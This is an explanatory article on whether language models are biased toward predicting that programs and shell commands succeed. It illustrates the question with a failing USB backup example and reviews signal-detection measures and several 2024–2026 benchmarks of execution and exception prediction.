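# Happy-path bias: how well language models predict crashes, timeouts and half-finished commands

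## How programs and commands fail, and what it means to predict a failure

Happy-path bias is the suspected tendency of language models to predict that a program or command will succeed when it will crash, hang or stop halfway. Programmers call the course of events in which every step works the "happy path". The bias would matter in practice because many language models now work as agents, using tools such as a terminal to run commands and read the results. An agent chooses each command based on a stated or implied prediction of what it will do. A model has the bias if it predicts success more often than the evidence available to it warrants, not merely if it is sometimes wrong. Whether language models have this bias is still being tested.

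### Five ways a run can end

A run can succeed, with every intended effect in place, or it can finish with a wrong result without reporting an error. For example, when a Java program multiplies two large whole numbers, the product may be too big for the space the language sets aside for it. The program then continues with a wrong number, and nothing in the output shows where it went wrong.

Other failures produce a signal. Inside a program this is usually an exception, which stops the program's normal course unless the program handles it. Grinnell College's *When things go wrong*, a course text on Java, describes a program that updates itself by reading a network address from a file, opening a connection, downloading a patch, installing it and recording the success. If the file is missing, the first step throws an exception and, without a handler, the program skips the other four. A handler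 could substitute a fallback address and let the run continue. An exception therefore doesn't always cause a crash, and predicting how the run ends requires reading the handlers as well as the line that fails.

When a command finishes, it returns an exit code, by convention zero for success and any other number for failure. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the manual for Bash (a common shell, the program that reads typed commands and runs them), explains that using zero for success leaves the other numbers free to indicate different kinds of failure. Bash returns 127 if it cannot find the command, 126 if it finds the command but cannot execute it, and 128 plus the signal's number if a fatal signal ends the command. A zero does not always mean that everything worked. According to GNU's *cp*, the copying command can, with one of its options, fail to copy a file's security label and still return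 zero.

Some runs never end or take too long, so they need a time limit. GNU's *timeout* sends a stop signal to a command that is still running after a given time, and normally returns 124. Whether a run counts as a timeout therefore depends on the limit as well as the program. In one of the manual's examples, a command ignores the stop signal sent after five seconds and finishes normally after twenty. *timeout* still returns 124, although the command did everything it was meant to do.

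Partial completion occurs when a run stops after only some of its effects have taken place. It can accompany an exception, a non-zero exit code or a timeout, because it describes what the run left behind rather than how it ended. For example, a copy command with a misspelt file name fails without changing any files, but one that hits its time limit leaves an incomplete copy. Both return a non-zero exit code, which alone may not be enough to work out the state of the files.

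### A backup on a drive that fills up

Suppose someone wants to move a project of ten 1 GB files from a laptop to a USB drive with 6.5 GB free. They plan to use three commands: `mkdir` to create a backup folder on the drive, `cp` to copy the project into it, and `rm` to delete the original. There are two obvious ways to put these commands on one line.

```
mkdir /usb/backup ; cp -R project /usb/backup ; rm -r project

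mkdir /usb/backup && cp -R project /usb/backup && rm -r project
```

According to GNU's *Lists of Commands*, the shell runs commands separated by semicolons in order, whether or not the previous one succeeded. With `&&`, it runs the next command only if the previous one returned zero.

The folder causes no problems in either version, and the first six files copy successfully. The drive runs out of space during the seventh. `cp` passes data to the operating system in pieces, through a call named "write". According to Linux man-pages' *write(2)*, when space runs out, the call can store part of a piece and return the number of bytes it stored. The next call then fails with an error meaning that the device has no room for the data. Under POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, `cp` then prints a message, closes the file and ends with an exit code above zero, according to the POSIX Programmer's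 Manual's *cp(1p)*.

`cp` may leave the half-written seventh file in place. *CP(1)*, a BSD manual page, gives the reason that deleting the partial copy could lose more data if the source can't be recovered. POSIX also doesn't specify whether `cp` continues to the remaining files after a write error. Because `cp` creates each file before writing its contents, a version that continues may leave files eight to ten empty in the backup, and a listing of the folder would still show all ten names.

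| After this step | Commands joined by `;` | Commands joined by `&&` |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir` | Original: ten files. Backup: empty folder. | Original: ten files. Backup: empty folder. |
| `cp` | Original: ten files. Backup: six whole files and half of the seventh. | Original: ten files. Backup: six whole files and half of the seventh. |
| `rm` | Original: gone. Backup: six whole files and half of the seventh. | `rm` does not run. Original: ten files. Backup: six whole files and half of the seventh. |

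The semicolon version loses three and a half gigabytes and still returns zero, because the line's exit code is that of its last command, `rm`, which successfully deleted the project. The only trace of the loss is the message from `cp` somewhere in the output. The `&&` version returns the error code from `cp` and leaves an incomplete backup and an intact original.

By default, an exception in Java prevents the later steps from running, while the shell goes on to the next command after one fails. The programmer or the shell user can change this behavior.

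`&&` protects only against failures that show up in the exit code. According to the Linux man-pages, a successful write does not guarantee that the data has reached the disk, and some file systems report the error only on a later call. Suppose `cp` copies a project to a USB drive and returns zero, so `&&` lets `rm` delete the original. If somebody pulls out the drive a second later, data can still be lost.

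### Atomic operations

An operation is atomic if either all of its effects take place or none do. The standard example is a database transaction. *Transactions*, in the manual for the PostgreSQL database, describes a transaction as bundling several steps into an "all-or-nothing operation": if a failure prevents it from completing, none of the steps affect the database. File systems offer something similar on a small scale. *rename(2)*, in the Linux man-pages, states that when a program renames a file over an existing one, other programs will never find the name missing during the replacement. If the backup folder had been in the same file system on the laptop's own disk, a single rename could have moved the whole project there without copying any data, so the project could not have been left half-copied.

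Most sequences of commands have nothing like this. Each command changes the disk as it goes, and the shell keeps no record that would let it undo `mkdir` when `cp` fails. The standard `mv` command, which moves files, has the same problem when the source and destination are on different disks. OpenBSD's *mv* describes such a move as equivalent to removing whatever is at the destination, copying the source there, and then removing the source, with the steps joined by `&&`. The Open Group's *mv*, the current POSIX text, allows the command to leave a partial copy behind but requires that either the source or the destination be complete wherever it stops. When the drive fills up, the `&&` version of the backup line meets that requirement, but the semicolon version doesn't.

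Agents also call tools on other people's servers, to send a message, say, or to make a payment, and there the response can be wrong as well as the effects incomplete. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a call by four things: the action *a*, the response *r* that comes back, the state of the world *S* before the call and the state *S′* after it. They count a tool as atomic if and only if

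$$r \equiv (S \to S')$$

which is to say that the response faithfully reflects the change, and the action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. This asks for more than all-or-nothing effects, since the response must be accurate too.

Real tools break the condition in both directions. A request with several parts may take effect only in part and still return a success code. A network connection can also time out after the server has acted, so that the agent reads an error about a payment that went through, and a retry pays twice. When updates are delayed, an action can succeed while a check made immediately afterwards returns the old data. Even a file rename can produce a misleading error. On a network drive, the server can rename the file and crash before it confirms, so the repeated request fails and the program gets an error for a rename that took place.

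*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes, roughly, wrapping everything an agent does in a transaction. The effects of a whole series of calls become visible only once the required steps and checks have succeeded. Otherwise, the system rolls them back or compensates for them, for instance by cancelling a booking. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult because agents make up their workflow as they go and often use outside resources that don't support transactions. *Atomix* (2026) notes that going back to a saved checkpoint restores the agent's memory but does not unsend an email.

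### Predicting a failure and noticing one

Execution prediction means stating what code or a command will do without running it. A prediction about the backup line could cover only whether it succeeds, which of the five outcomes occurs, or exactly which files will be where afterwards. Only the last is much use for planning a recovery.

How accurately a failure can be predicted depends on what the predictor knows. If it knows that the project takes up 10 GB and the drive has 6.5 GB free, it can work out that the project won't fit. A predictor that sees only the text of the three commands has no particular reason to expect a full drive, so "this will work" is a sensible guess, even though it is wrong.

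Noticing a failure is a different task from predicting one, because the command has already run and the evidence is in its exit code, its messages and the state of the files. Programmers have long argued over how much to check beforehand and how much to leave to error handling afterwards, and Grinnell College sets out the main considerations. Checking first catches errors as early as possible and forces the programmer to think about what the code needs. But it can double the work, since a program that confirms a list contains only numbers before adding them up has to go through the list twice. There is also no useful check for some failures, such as a power cut or a digger cutting through a network cable. A check can also become out of date, for example if another program fills the drive after someone looks at the free space but before the copy needs it.

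So an agent cannot rely only on prediction or only on reading the output. Prediction matters most just before a step that nobody can undo, because the output may arrive too late. If an agent sends the semicolon line in one piece, it reads the message from `cp` after `rm` has already deleted the files. If it sends the three commands one at a time, it can read the message before it runs `rm`.

The later check also has to be able to detect the failure. If three of ten backup files are empty, an agent that lists the folder and counts ten names would wrongly conclude that the backup succeeded. Mansoor and colleagues similarly point out that a check that a database record exists will pass a record that lacks half its required fields.

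A false success is a prediction that a run will succeed when it fails, and a false error is a prediction that a run will fail when it succeeds. In the backup example, someone who trusts a false success about the copy can lose three and a half gigabytes of work, whereas a false error would lead to a needless check or a trip to buy a bigger drive. The harm is not always so unequal, since an agent that expects failure everywhere gets little done. A count of false successes does not by itself establish a bias, because it grows with the number of failing runs in the test.

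Both definitions assume that someone has already decided whether the run failed. For the semicolon line, that decision depends on the criterion, because the command returned a successful exit code but destroyed part of the project. A test that checks only exit codes would count "this will succeed" as a correct prediction.

If every step works, both versions of the line give the same result, a full backup and no original. An agent that considers only this case has no reason to prefer `&&`, send the commands separately or compare sizes first. It also has no plan for what to do if the `&&` version stops partway, leaving a full drive, six good files, half of a seventh and the original still in place. Running the line again, the obvious reaction, adds confusion because `mkdir` now fails on the existing folder, `&&` stops the line there, and the new error message is about the folder, not the lack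 of space. To recover, the agent has to work out which copies are complete, delete the half-written one, find room for the rest, and leave the original alone until a comparison of the two folders shows no differences.

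## How to tell a bias toward success from a sensible guess

Most commands that agents run succeed, so an agent that expects success will usually be right. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), which tested agents exploring code repositories through a shell, found errors in 1.7% to 2.2% of their tool calls. In *EmailBench* (2026), a set of office tasks for agents, four of Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 tool calls visibly failed. Timeouts were rarer still. In the logs that *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected from six developers, a time limit ended 81 of 52,953 shell calls.

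These figures mostly count failures that left a visible sign, so the true failure rates are probably higher. *EmailBench* points out that a successful call can still return incomplete data, use the wrong filter or do something nobody intended, and Sonnet 4.5's task pass rate was much lower than its call success rate. But someone who knows only that an agent is about to run a command should still predict success.

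A sensible guess relies on the base rate of failure, the share of runs in a given set that fail. A model's predictions should reflect that rate along with the other evidence.

### Counts and rates

A yes-or-no prediction about a run can turn out in four ways.

| | Run succeeds | Run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts success | Correct | False success |
| Model predicts failure | False error | Correct |

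The false-success rate is the number of false successes divided by the number of runs that really fail. The false-error rate is the number of false errors divided by the number of runs that really succeed. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so adding more failing runs of the same kind changes neither.

Suppose we test a model with a false-success rate of 20% and a false-error rate of 5% on two sets of 1,000 runs. In the first set, 20 runs fail, which is close to the proportion agents meet when exploring repositories. In the second set, 833 fail. This matches the exit-code prediction test in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), where five of every six programs contain an error.

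| | 20 of 1,000 fail | 833 of 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| False successes | 4 | 167 |
| False errors | 49 | 8 |
| Correct predictions of success | 931 | 159 |
| Correct predictions of failure | 16 | 666 |

Judged by the counts, the same model looks far too pessimistic on one set and far too optimistic on the other. If *f* is the share of runs that fail, this model produces more false successes than false errors when 0.20*f* > 0.05(1 − *f*), that is, when more than 20% of the runs fail.

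Accuracy doesn't show whether the model is biased toward success either. The model predicts 94.7% of the runs in the first set correctly, but a program that always printed "success" would get 98% right, with a false-success rate of 100%. The model's predictions of success are correct 99.6% of the time in the first set but only 49% of the time in the second.

The rates carry over to a new test set only if its failures are about as easy to spot as those in the old one. For example, a model that predicts every failure caused by a missing bracket but none caused by a full drive will have a low false-success rate on a test with mostly missing brackets and a high one on a test with mostly full drives, even though its bias toward success hasn't changed.

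### Calibration

A model can also give a probability instead of a yes or no. It is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the runs it gives a 90% chance of success do succeed. Probabilities of success that are consistently too high would be fairly direct evidence of happy-path bias. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of completing a task before, during and after the attempt. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. But the agents were judging their own work on whole tasks, so the results don't show how the same models would judge a single command written by somebody else.

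A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to spot failures. If it gives every run a 98% chance of success, it is perfectly calibrated on the set with 20 failures, but its forecasts don't help find them. On the set with 833 failures, the same forecasts are too high by 81 percentage points.

The expected calibration error, a common measure of forecast accuracy, groups forecasts by their stated probability and averages the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency. It ignores the direction of each gap, so overestimating success and underestimating it can give the same score. Cacioli (2026) argues in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that such measures also mix a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with its tendency to answer confidently or cautiously.

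### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgment, separates a model's sensitivity from its criterion. It assumes that each run gives the model some amount of evidence of failure, and that the model predicts failure when this amount passes a threshold called the criterion. Sensitivity is how much this evidence differs between runs that fail and runs that succeed.

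Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *H* is the share of failing runs that the model predicts will fail, or one minus the false-success rate, and *F* is the false-error rate. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. A *d′* of zero means the model's predictions do not distinguish failing runs from successful ones. A positive *c* means the predictions are biased toward success.

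For the model in the example, *H* is 0.80 and *F* is 0.05, so *d′* is about 2.49 and *c* is about 0.40. The model distinguishes failures from successes fairly well and leans somewhat toward predicting success.

Two models can have the same false-success rate for different reasons. A model that guesses by coin toss misses 50% of failures and wrongly flags 50% of successes, which gives a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of 0. Another that also misses 50% of failures but flags only 1% of successes has a *d′* of about 2.33 and a *c* of about 1.16. The first model can't distinguish failures from successes, while the second can but rarely predicts failure. Asking the second to predict failure more often could help, but asking the first to do so would only reduce false successes at the expense of more false errors.

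Dong and colleagues found a real pair like this when they tested whether models call a tool at the right times. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it on most examples.

A positive *c* is not necessarily a mistake, because the sensible threshold depends on the base rate. Under the theory's usual assumptions (two bell curves of equal width), the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is

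$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-f}{f}$$

At the example model's sensitivity, this threshold is about 1.57 when 2% of runs fail and −0.65 when 83.3% fail. The table shows what the model would do at each threshold with the same sensitivity.

| Threshold | False-success rate | False-error rate | Mistakes when 20 fail | Mistakes when 833 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 63% | 0.2% | 15 | 522 |
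| 0.40 (the model's own) | 20% | 5% | 53 | 175 |
| −0.65 | 3% | 28% | 270 | 70 |

So when failures are this rare, a forecaster with the highest possible accuracy will miss nearly two thirds of them. Catching more would mean raising too many false alarms among the 980 runs that succeed. The example model, with its false-success rate of 20%, predicts failure too readily in the first set and not readily enough in the second. Whether that is a bias depends on the information available to the model. If that information didn't include the fact that five in six programs were broken, its threshold may have been reasonable for the programs it normally gets.

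One way to tell a bias toward success from a sensible guess is to change the base rate stated in the prompt. If the stated share of failures rises from 2% to 83.3%, the odds the model gives to failure should rise about 244-fold for the same program. Laubrock (2026) ran this kind of test in *Represented but misread*, asking models to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. When the stated base rate changed, base models, which have had no further training as assistants, adjusted their answers too little, and most of the post-trained versions adjusted theirs too much. If models handle code the same way, a base rate in the prompt would change their predictions, but not by the right amount.

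The measured threshold also depends on the test. Its zero point lies halfway between the failing and succeeding runs of one test, so it shifts when a test has subtler failures. Dong and colleagues therefore warn against comparing thresholds across tests that have only yes-or-no labels. They wrote their own questions about physical tools, such as whether to use a humidifier in a damp room, so that a fixed rule could compute how strongly the facts favored acting.

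They also found that a model's apparent threshold can reflect a tendency to use a particular word. When they reversed the wording so that "No" meant "go ahead", the apparent reluctance of four of the 16 models proved to come mostly from a tendency to answer "No". A test of execution prediction should likewise include both "Will this command succeed?" and "Will this command fail?"

*d′* also can't be calculated without a correction for a model that never predicts failure, because *z*(0) is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the usual remedy, a loglinear correction, which adds half a case to each count and one to each total. With 20 failing and 980 succeeding runs, it gives a model that always answers "success" a *d′* of about 1.3, even though the model has shown no ability to detect failures. A test with few failures should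 therefore report the raw counts as well.

### The LLM4VV bias score

In an earlier study, *LLM4VV*, Sollenberger, Patel and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the bias toward success as a single number. They used the model deepseek-coder-33b to judge test programs for compilers, the tools that turn source code into programs a machine can run. The test programs used OpenACC or OpenMP, two standards for running parts of a program in parallel. The researchers damaged a randomly chosen half of the hand-written files, for example by deleting a bracket, adding an undeclared variable or replacing the whole file with unrelated code. The model then had to say which files were valid.

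Their bias score adds one for each broken file that the model passes, subtracts one for each valid file that it fails, and divides the result by the number of mistakes. Writing *S* for false successes and *E* for false errors,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{S - E}{S + E}$$

A score of +1 means that every mistake passed a broken file, and −1 means that every mistake failed a valid one.

Because the formula uses counts, its score also depends on how many failures the set contains. The earlier example model, with rates of 20% and 5%, scores −0.85 on the set with 20 failures, +0.60 on an evenly split set, and +0.90 on the set with 833 failures. Sollenberger and colleagues avoided this reversal by splitting their files evenly, which ensures that the sign of the score always agrees with the sign of *c*. Someone who applied the formula to an agent's logs without an even split could still get a reversed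 sign.

Even on balanced sets, the size of the score is hard to interpret. A model with a false-success rate of 2% and a false-error rate of 0.5% would also score 0.60, although it makes a tenth as many mistakes. The study's own results show how poorly the score can reflect the quality of the judgments. In the last column below, the model also saw the compiler's output and the result of running the program.

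| | OpenACC, code only | OpenMP, code only | OpenMP, with compiler and run results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken files passed | 497 of 667 (75%) | 124 of 215 (58%) | 60 of 148 (41%) |
| Valid files failed | 82 of 668 (12%) | 132 of 216 (61%) | 11 of 148 (7%) |
| Bias score | 0.72 | −0.03 | 0.69 |

For OpenACC, the bias score and the error rates both show that the model passed too many files. For OpenMP, the model rejected 61% of the valid files and only 42% of the broken ones, which is worse than guessing (*d′* is about −0.48). Its bias score was still near zero, as a balanced judge's would be. With the extra information, both error rates fell and the bias score rose to 0.69. The two OpenMP sets contained different files, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a higher bias score can accompany better judgments.

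Detection also varied widely with the kind of damage. Given only the code, the model caught 80% of the OpenACC files that the researchers had replaced with unrelated code, but only 12% of those missing an opening bracket. In the OpenMP set, it caught 4% of the replaced files and 74% of those missing a bracket. The overall false-success rate for either set therefore depends heavily on how many files of each kind it contains.

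### Small risks over many steps

A prediction that is sensible for each step may not be sensible for a whole plan. If each of ten steps has a 2% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one step fails is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

or 18%. With 35 steps it passes 50%. "This step will work" is then still the best guess at every point, but "all of this will work" is more likely wrong than right.

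Whether the steps fail independently matters less here than one might expect. If all ten depend on the same network connection and fail together, the chance of at least one failure could be as low as 2%. If no two ever fail in the same attempt, it is 20%. The agents in *Agentic Repository Mining* resemble the worked example. One took 10.4 steps on average with an error rate of 1.7%, which gives about a 16% chance of at least one error per attempt if the steps are independent. Those errors were harmless because the agent could recover in the next step, unlike the failed copy followed by `rm` in the previous section's backup example.

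### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a step fails, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of a check that prevents the loss. Going ahead without checking costs *pL* on average, while checking costs *C* whether or not anything is wrong. The check pays when *C* is less than *pL*, or

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose that comparing the backup with the original takes one minute, and that redoing the lost work would take two eight-hour days, or 960 minutes. The check is worthwhile if the chance of a bad copy is above 1 in 960, about 0.1%. An agent that is correctly 98% sure of the copy should still compare the folders before it deletes anything, because a 2% chance of losing 960 minutes is an average loss of 19 minutes. If it skips the check, it has made a bad decision from an accurate forecast, so a skipped check alone doesn't show that an agent expects success too often.

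Real checks miss some failures. If a check catches only a share *r* of them, the rule becomes *p* > *C*/(*rL*), so a check that catches half of them needs twice the risk to justify it. Counting file names never detects empty files (*r* = 0), so it is not worth doing for that purpose. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a choice between checks of different strength: the stronger one is worth using if its extra cost is no more than the loss times the probability of an error times the extra share of errors caught. In that paper's model, a check on what a step receives cannot prevent errors that the step itself introduces, so even a perfect check has limited value if most errors arise within the step.

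A check is also useless if no result would change what the agent does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives this for agents that can act, check first or refuse. The agent would go ahead even after a bad result if little is at stake, and would refuse even after a good result if a great deal is at stake and the check is unreliable. The check can be worth running only between these two points.

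### Where a bias could come from

Suppose a model does turn out to have a high false-success rate. There are several possible causes, and they predict different patterns of mistakes.

A model may wrongly predict success because the prompt lacks the information that decides the outcome. If so, false successes should cluster where that information is hidden and largely disappear once the prompt states it. Like a failure to foresee the full drive in the backup example, this would not be a bias. Yang and colleagues showed how much can depend on such information by running commands that stop to ask a question, such as whether to overwrite a file. With a terminal at which nobody typed, 123 of 125 commands hung. With the input closed, so that a program trying to read an answer found none, 14 of 156 hung and 18 returned zero without doing what they were supposed to do. The text of a command rarely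 reveals which situation applies. Yang and colleagues also tried to predict from the text alone which commands would wait for input. On unfamiliar families of programs, their best predictor reached an average precision of 0.477 with an open pipe and 0.395 with a terminal, where 1 would be perfect.

Long programs could cause false successes if the model loses track of the details as it works through the steps. If so, sensitivity should fall with length, and false errors should rise along with false successes. A lean toward success would need another explanation, such as the model defaulting to "it works" when it loses track. *Debugging code world models* (2026) examines models that predict the output of code by simulating its execution, and separates wrong predictions from simulations that ran out of room before reaching an answer. A test that records only right and wrong would count these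 unfinished simulations as mistakes, although they are not false successes. The models also had trouble with text strings, which made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions in a benchmark of short Python programs.

A model might also work out what a program is for and predict the intended result without tracing the code. If so, misleading function names and comments should raise the false-success rate, and neutral names should lower it. Given a broken sorting program, the model should predict a correctly sorted list rather than a random wrong answer. Program length need not matter, because even a five-line program with an obvious purpose can divide by zero.

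Training that rewards confident answers is another possible cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so models always score better on average by guessing. In experiments with small models, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found the most overconfidence when the reward depended only on correctness. But overconfidence alone would make predicted probabilities too extreme for both crashes and successes, so it wouldn't explain a lean toward success.

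Overconfidence could still bias a model toward predicting success when it judges its own work, because predicting that its command will run amounts to predicting that it wrote the command correctly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies this kind of overconfidence in models trained to follow instructions. A simple test would be to show a model the same command twice, once as its own and once as the user's, and compare the predicted chances of success.

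The most obvious possible cause is the training text. People publish working code and tutorials in which every command works, and they seldom publish the crashed attempts that came before. If this is the cause, base models should already have the bias, it should be strongest for failures that people rarely write about, and training on failed runs should reduce it. Marinov and colleagues found indirect evidence for this explanation. Models predicted less accurately when familiar symbols were given new meanings, which suggests that they relied on patterns learned in training. That result doesn't show that the patterns come from a shortage of failing code, or that they favor success.

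Direct evidence would come from training otherwise identical models on text with different shares of failed runs and comparing their false-success rates on the same programs. In a similar experiment on authorship, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages. An experiment with failed runs would therefore need to test kinds of failure absent from the added data, since a model could learn to predict missing files and still overlook a full drive.

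## Tests that ask whether a program will run or crash

Researchers can test directly for a bias toward success by showing a model a program, asking whether it will fail, and comparing the answer with the real outcome. Several groups have built such tests since 2024. Most wanted to measure how well models understand code, so their headline scores often don't show whether models wrongly predict success more often than failure.

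### A lean toward "pass" in GPT-4

An early study shows the direction of the bias, because half of its cases pass and half fail. Hora (2024), in *Predicting Test Results without Execution*, asked GPT-4 whether tests of Python's standard library would pass. Each test calls a library function and compares the result with an expected value. Hora picked ten tests, one simple and one complex from each of five libraries, and edited each by hand into ten versions that pass and ten that fail. One failing version, for example, has extra blank spaces around the expected text.

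| | Failing tests that GPT-4 expected to pass | Passing tests that GPT-4 expected to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tests | 9 of 50 (18%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Complex tests | 20 of 50 (40%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| All tests | 29 of 100 | 9 of 100 |

The counts for simple and complex tests follow from the percentages Hora reports. GPT-4 missed failures about three times as often as it raised false alarms. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity (*d′*) was about 1.89 and its bias (*c*) about 0.39, a moderate lean toward predicting success. Both error rates roughly doubled from simple to complex tests, and *d′* fell from about 2.47 to 1.43. GPT-4 already leaned toward predicting success on the simple tests (*c* was about 0.32, against 0.46 on the complex ones), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the lean.

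The result is suggestive, but the 200 cases are variants of only ten tests, and the false-success rate ranged from 2 in 20 for one library to 8 in 20 for two others. The prompt also required a rationale only for a predicted failure, so answering "fail" took more work. Hora chose the standard library because its code was in GPT-4's training data, and the original tests all pass. A model that recalled the original and missed the edit would therefore answer "pass" even if it had no general bias toward predicting success. Hora also noticed that some answers seemed to rely on the comments instead of the code, and that in others GPT-4 analyzed the test correctly but gave the wrong verdict.

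### Naming the exception

A failed test is a mild failure, since the code usually runs but produces the wrong value. *THROWBENCH* (Prenner and Robbes, 2025) focuses on programs that crash. Prenner and Robbes ran short programs submitted to programming contests on test inputs and kept those that threw an exception. They added one correct program for every ten faulty ones. The resulting set has 2,466 programs in Python, Java, C# and Ruby, with a median length of 18 lines and 37 types of exception. One Java program reads −1 and 0 as input and divides the first number by the second.

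The model sees the program, the input and a list of possible exceptions for that language, and must pick one or answer that there will be none. Prenner and Robbes score the answers with F1, which combines two shares. Precision (*P*) is the share of a model's answers of a given type that are right. Recall (*R*) is the share of programs of that type that the model identifies. If the model gives an answer *A* times, *T* of them correctly, and it is the right answer for *N* programs, then

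$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2T}{A+N}$$

The score is low if either share is low. For instance, a model that identifies only 10% of the divisions by zero, but is right every time it predicts one, gets an F1 of 18%.

Six open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored between 19% (CodeLlama) and 38% (Qwen2.5-Coder) overall. Their scores depended heavily on the exception.

| Cause of the exception | Language | Programs | F1, lowest and highest of six models |
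|---|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | Python | 72 | 38% to 70% |
| Division by zero | Java | 71 | 36% to 70% |
| Division by zero | C# | 51 | 11% to 73% |
| Null reference | Java | 36 | 0% to 17% |
| Null reference | C# | 26 | 0% to 7% |
| Overflow | Python | 39 | 0% to 26% |
| Overflow | C# | 77 | 0% to 44% |

A null reference error occurs when code tries to use an object through a variable that holds nothing, and an overflow occurs when a number is too large for its type. One plausible reason for the gap is that a division is visible in the code and the reader only has to check the divisor, whereas finding a null reference requires tracing where a variable was left empty. Overflow is less uniformly hard than Prenner and Robbes suggest, since four of the six models reached 39% or more on it in C#.

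These low F1 scores don't establish that models overlook crashes, because F1 doesn't distinguish overlooking a crash from naming the wrong exception. The separate score for "no exception" doesn't show whether a model gives that answer too often or too rarely. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 30.5% on it in Python, where 75 of the 834 programs are correct, and either kind of error could have produced that score.

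| | Rarely predicts success | Often predicts success |
|---|---|---|
| "No exception" answers | 30 | 417 |
| Of these, correct | 16 | 75 |
| False successes among 759 failing programs | 14 (2%) | 342 (45%) |
| False errors among 75 correct programs | up to 59 (79%) | 0 |
| F1 for "no exception" | 30.5% | 30.5% |

The model on the left leans heavily towards predicting a crash, while the one on the right leans heavily towards predicting a clean run. A program that always printed "no exception" would score 16.5% here, not far below CodeLlama's 18.4%. Prenner and Robbes's published tables don't show how often the models wrongly predicted success, but anyone could count these cases because they released all the models' answers.

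### Prompts that presuppose an answer

The models in that test are also old now. Newer ones do much better, though how much better depends on how the question is asked. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) started from CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions in which the model predicts what a function returns for a given input. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model of December 2025, gets 99% of the original questions right. Spiess and colleagues generated new inputs by making small automatic changes to the old ones, and set aside 834 that made a function raise an exception or exceed a five-second limit.

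The standard CRUXEval prompt contains an instruction to fill in the returned value and two examples of functions that work, but it doesn't mention exceptions. The researchers tested it unchanged and with two additions, separately and together. One addition was an instruction to analyze the type of every variable (such as number, text or list). The other was an instruction to name the exception if the code raised one, with an example. The table gives the share of failing runs for which each model predicted any exception, even the wrong one.

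| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15% | 51% | 73% |
| With types | 16% | 84% | 75% |
| With exceptions | 89% | 99% | 94% |
| With both | 91% | 99.6% | 96% |

When the prompt mentioned exceptions, GPT-5.2's false-success rate fell from 85% to 11%, counting any answer other than an exception as a prediction of success. Its rate of naming the exact exception rose from 15% to 81%. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-5.2 can foresee a crash in a short function.

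The jump may mean that the model had recognized the crash but still supplied a value because the prompt required one. Spiess and colleagues favor something like this, noting that models trained to follow instructions may follow them too literally. Or the model may not have looked for crashes until the prompt raised the possibility, which would be a happy-path bias in the practical sense. Gemini's results lend some support to the second explanation, at least in its own case. The instruction about types didn't invite it to report exceptions, yet it predicted them in 84% of the failing runs, up from 51%. The same instruction made almost no difference to GPT-5.2, so the cause may differ between the two models.

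Prompting for failures also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on inputs that run normally, from 81% to 76% with the combined prompt. Spiess and colleagues found that it now wrongly predicted an exception in about 4% of the cases where it had previously given the right value, but they couldn't explain the rest of the drop. Gemini stayed at 99%, and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, improved very slightly. For these two models, at least, the better detection of failures didn't come only from a greater readiness to answer "exception".

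A prompt can also push a model towards predicting errors. In *Cerberus* (2025), which proposes a system for finding runtime errors without running the code, a plain prompt asked a model to list all the exceptions that a Java program could trigger. The model wrongly listed `NumberFormatException`, the error for text that can't be read as a number, for at least 42 of 100 programs. The question covers any possible input rather than one particular run, so the figure isn't comparable with a false-error rate on CRUXEval. But asking for a list of exceptions implies that there are some, just as asking for a return value implies that the function returns one, so part of what looks like the model's expectation in either test comes from the wording of the prompt.

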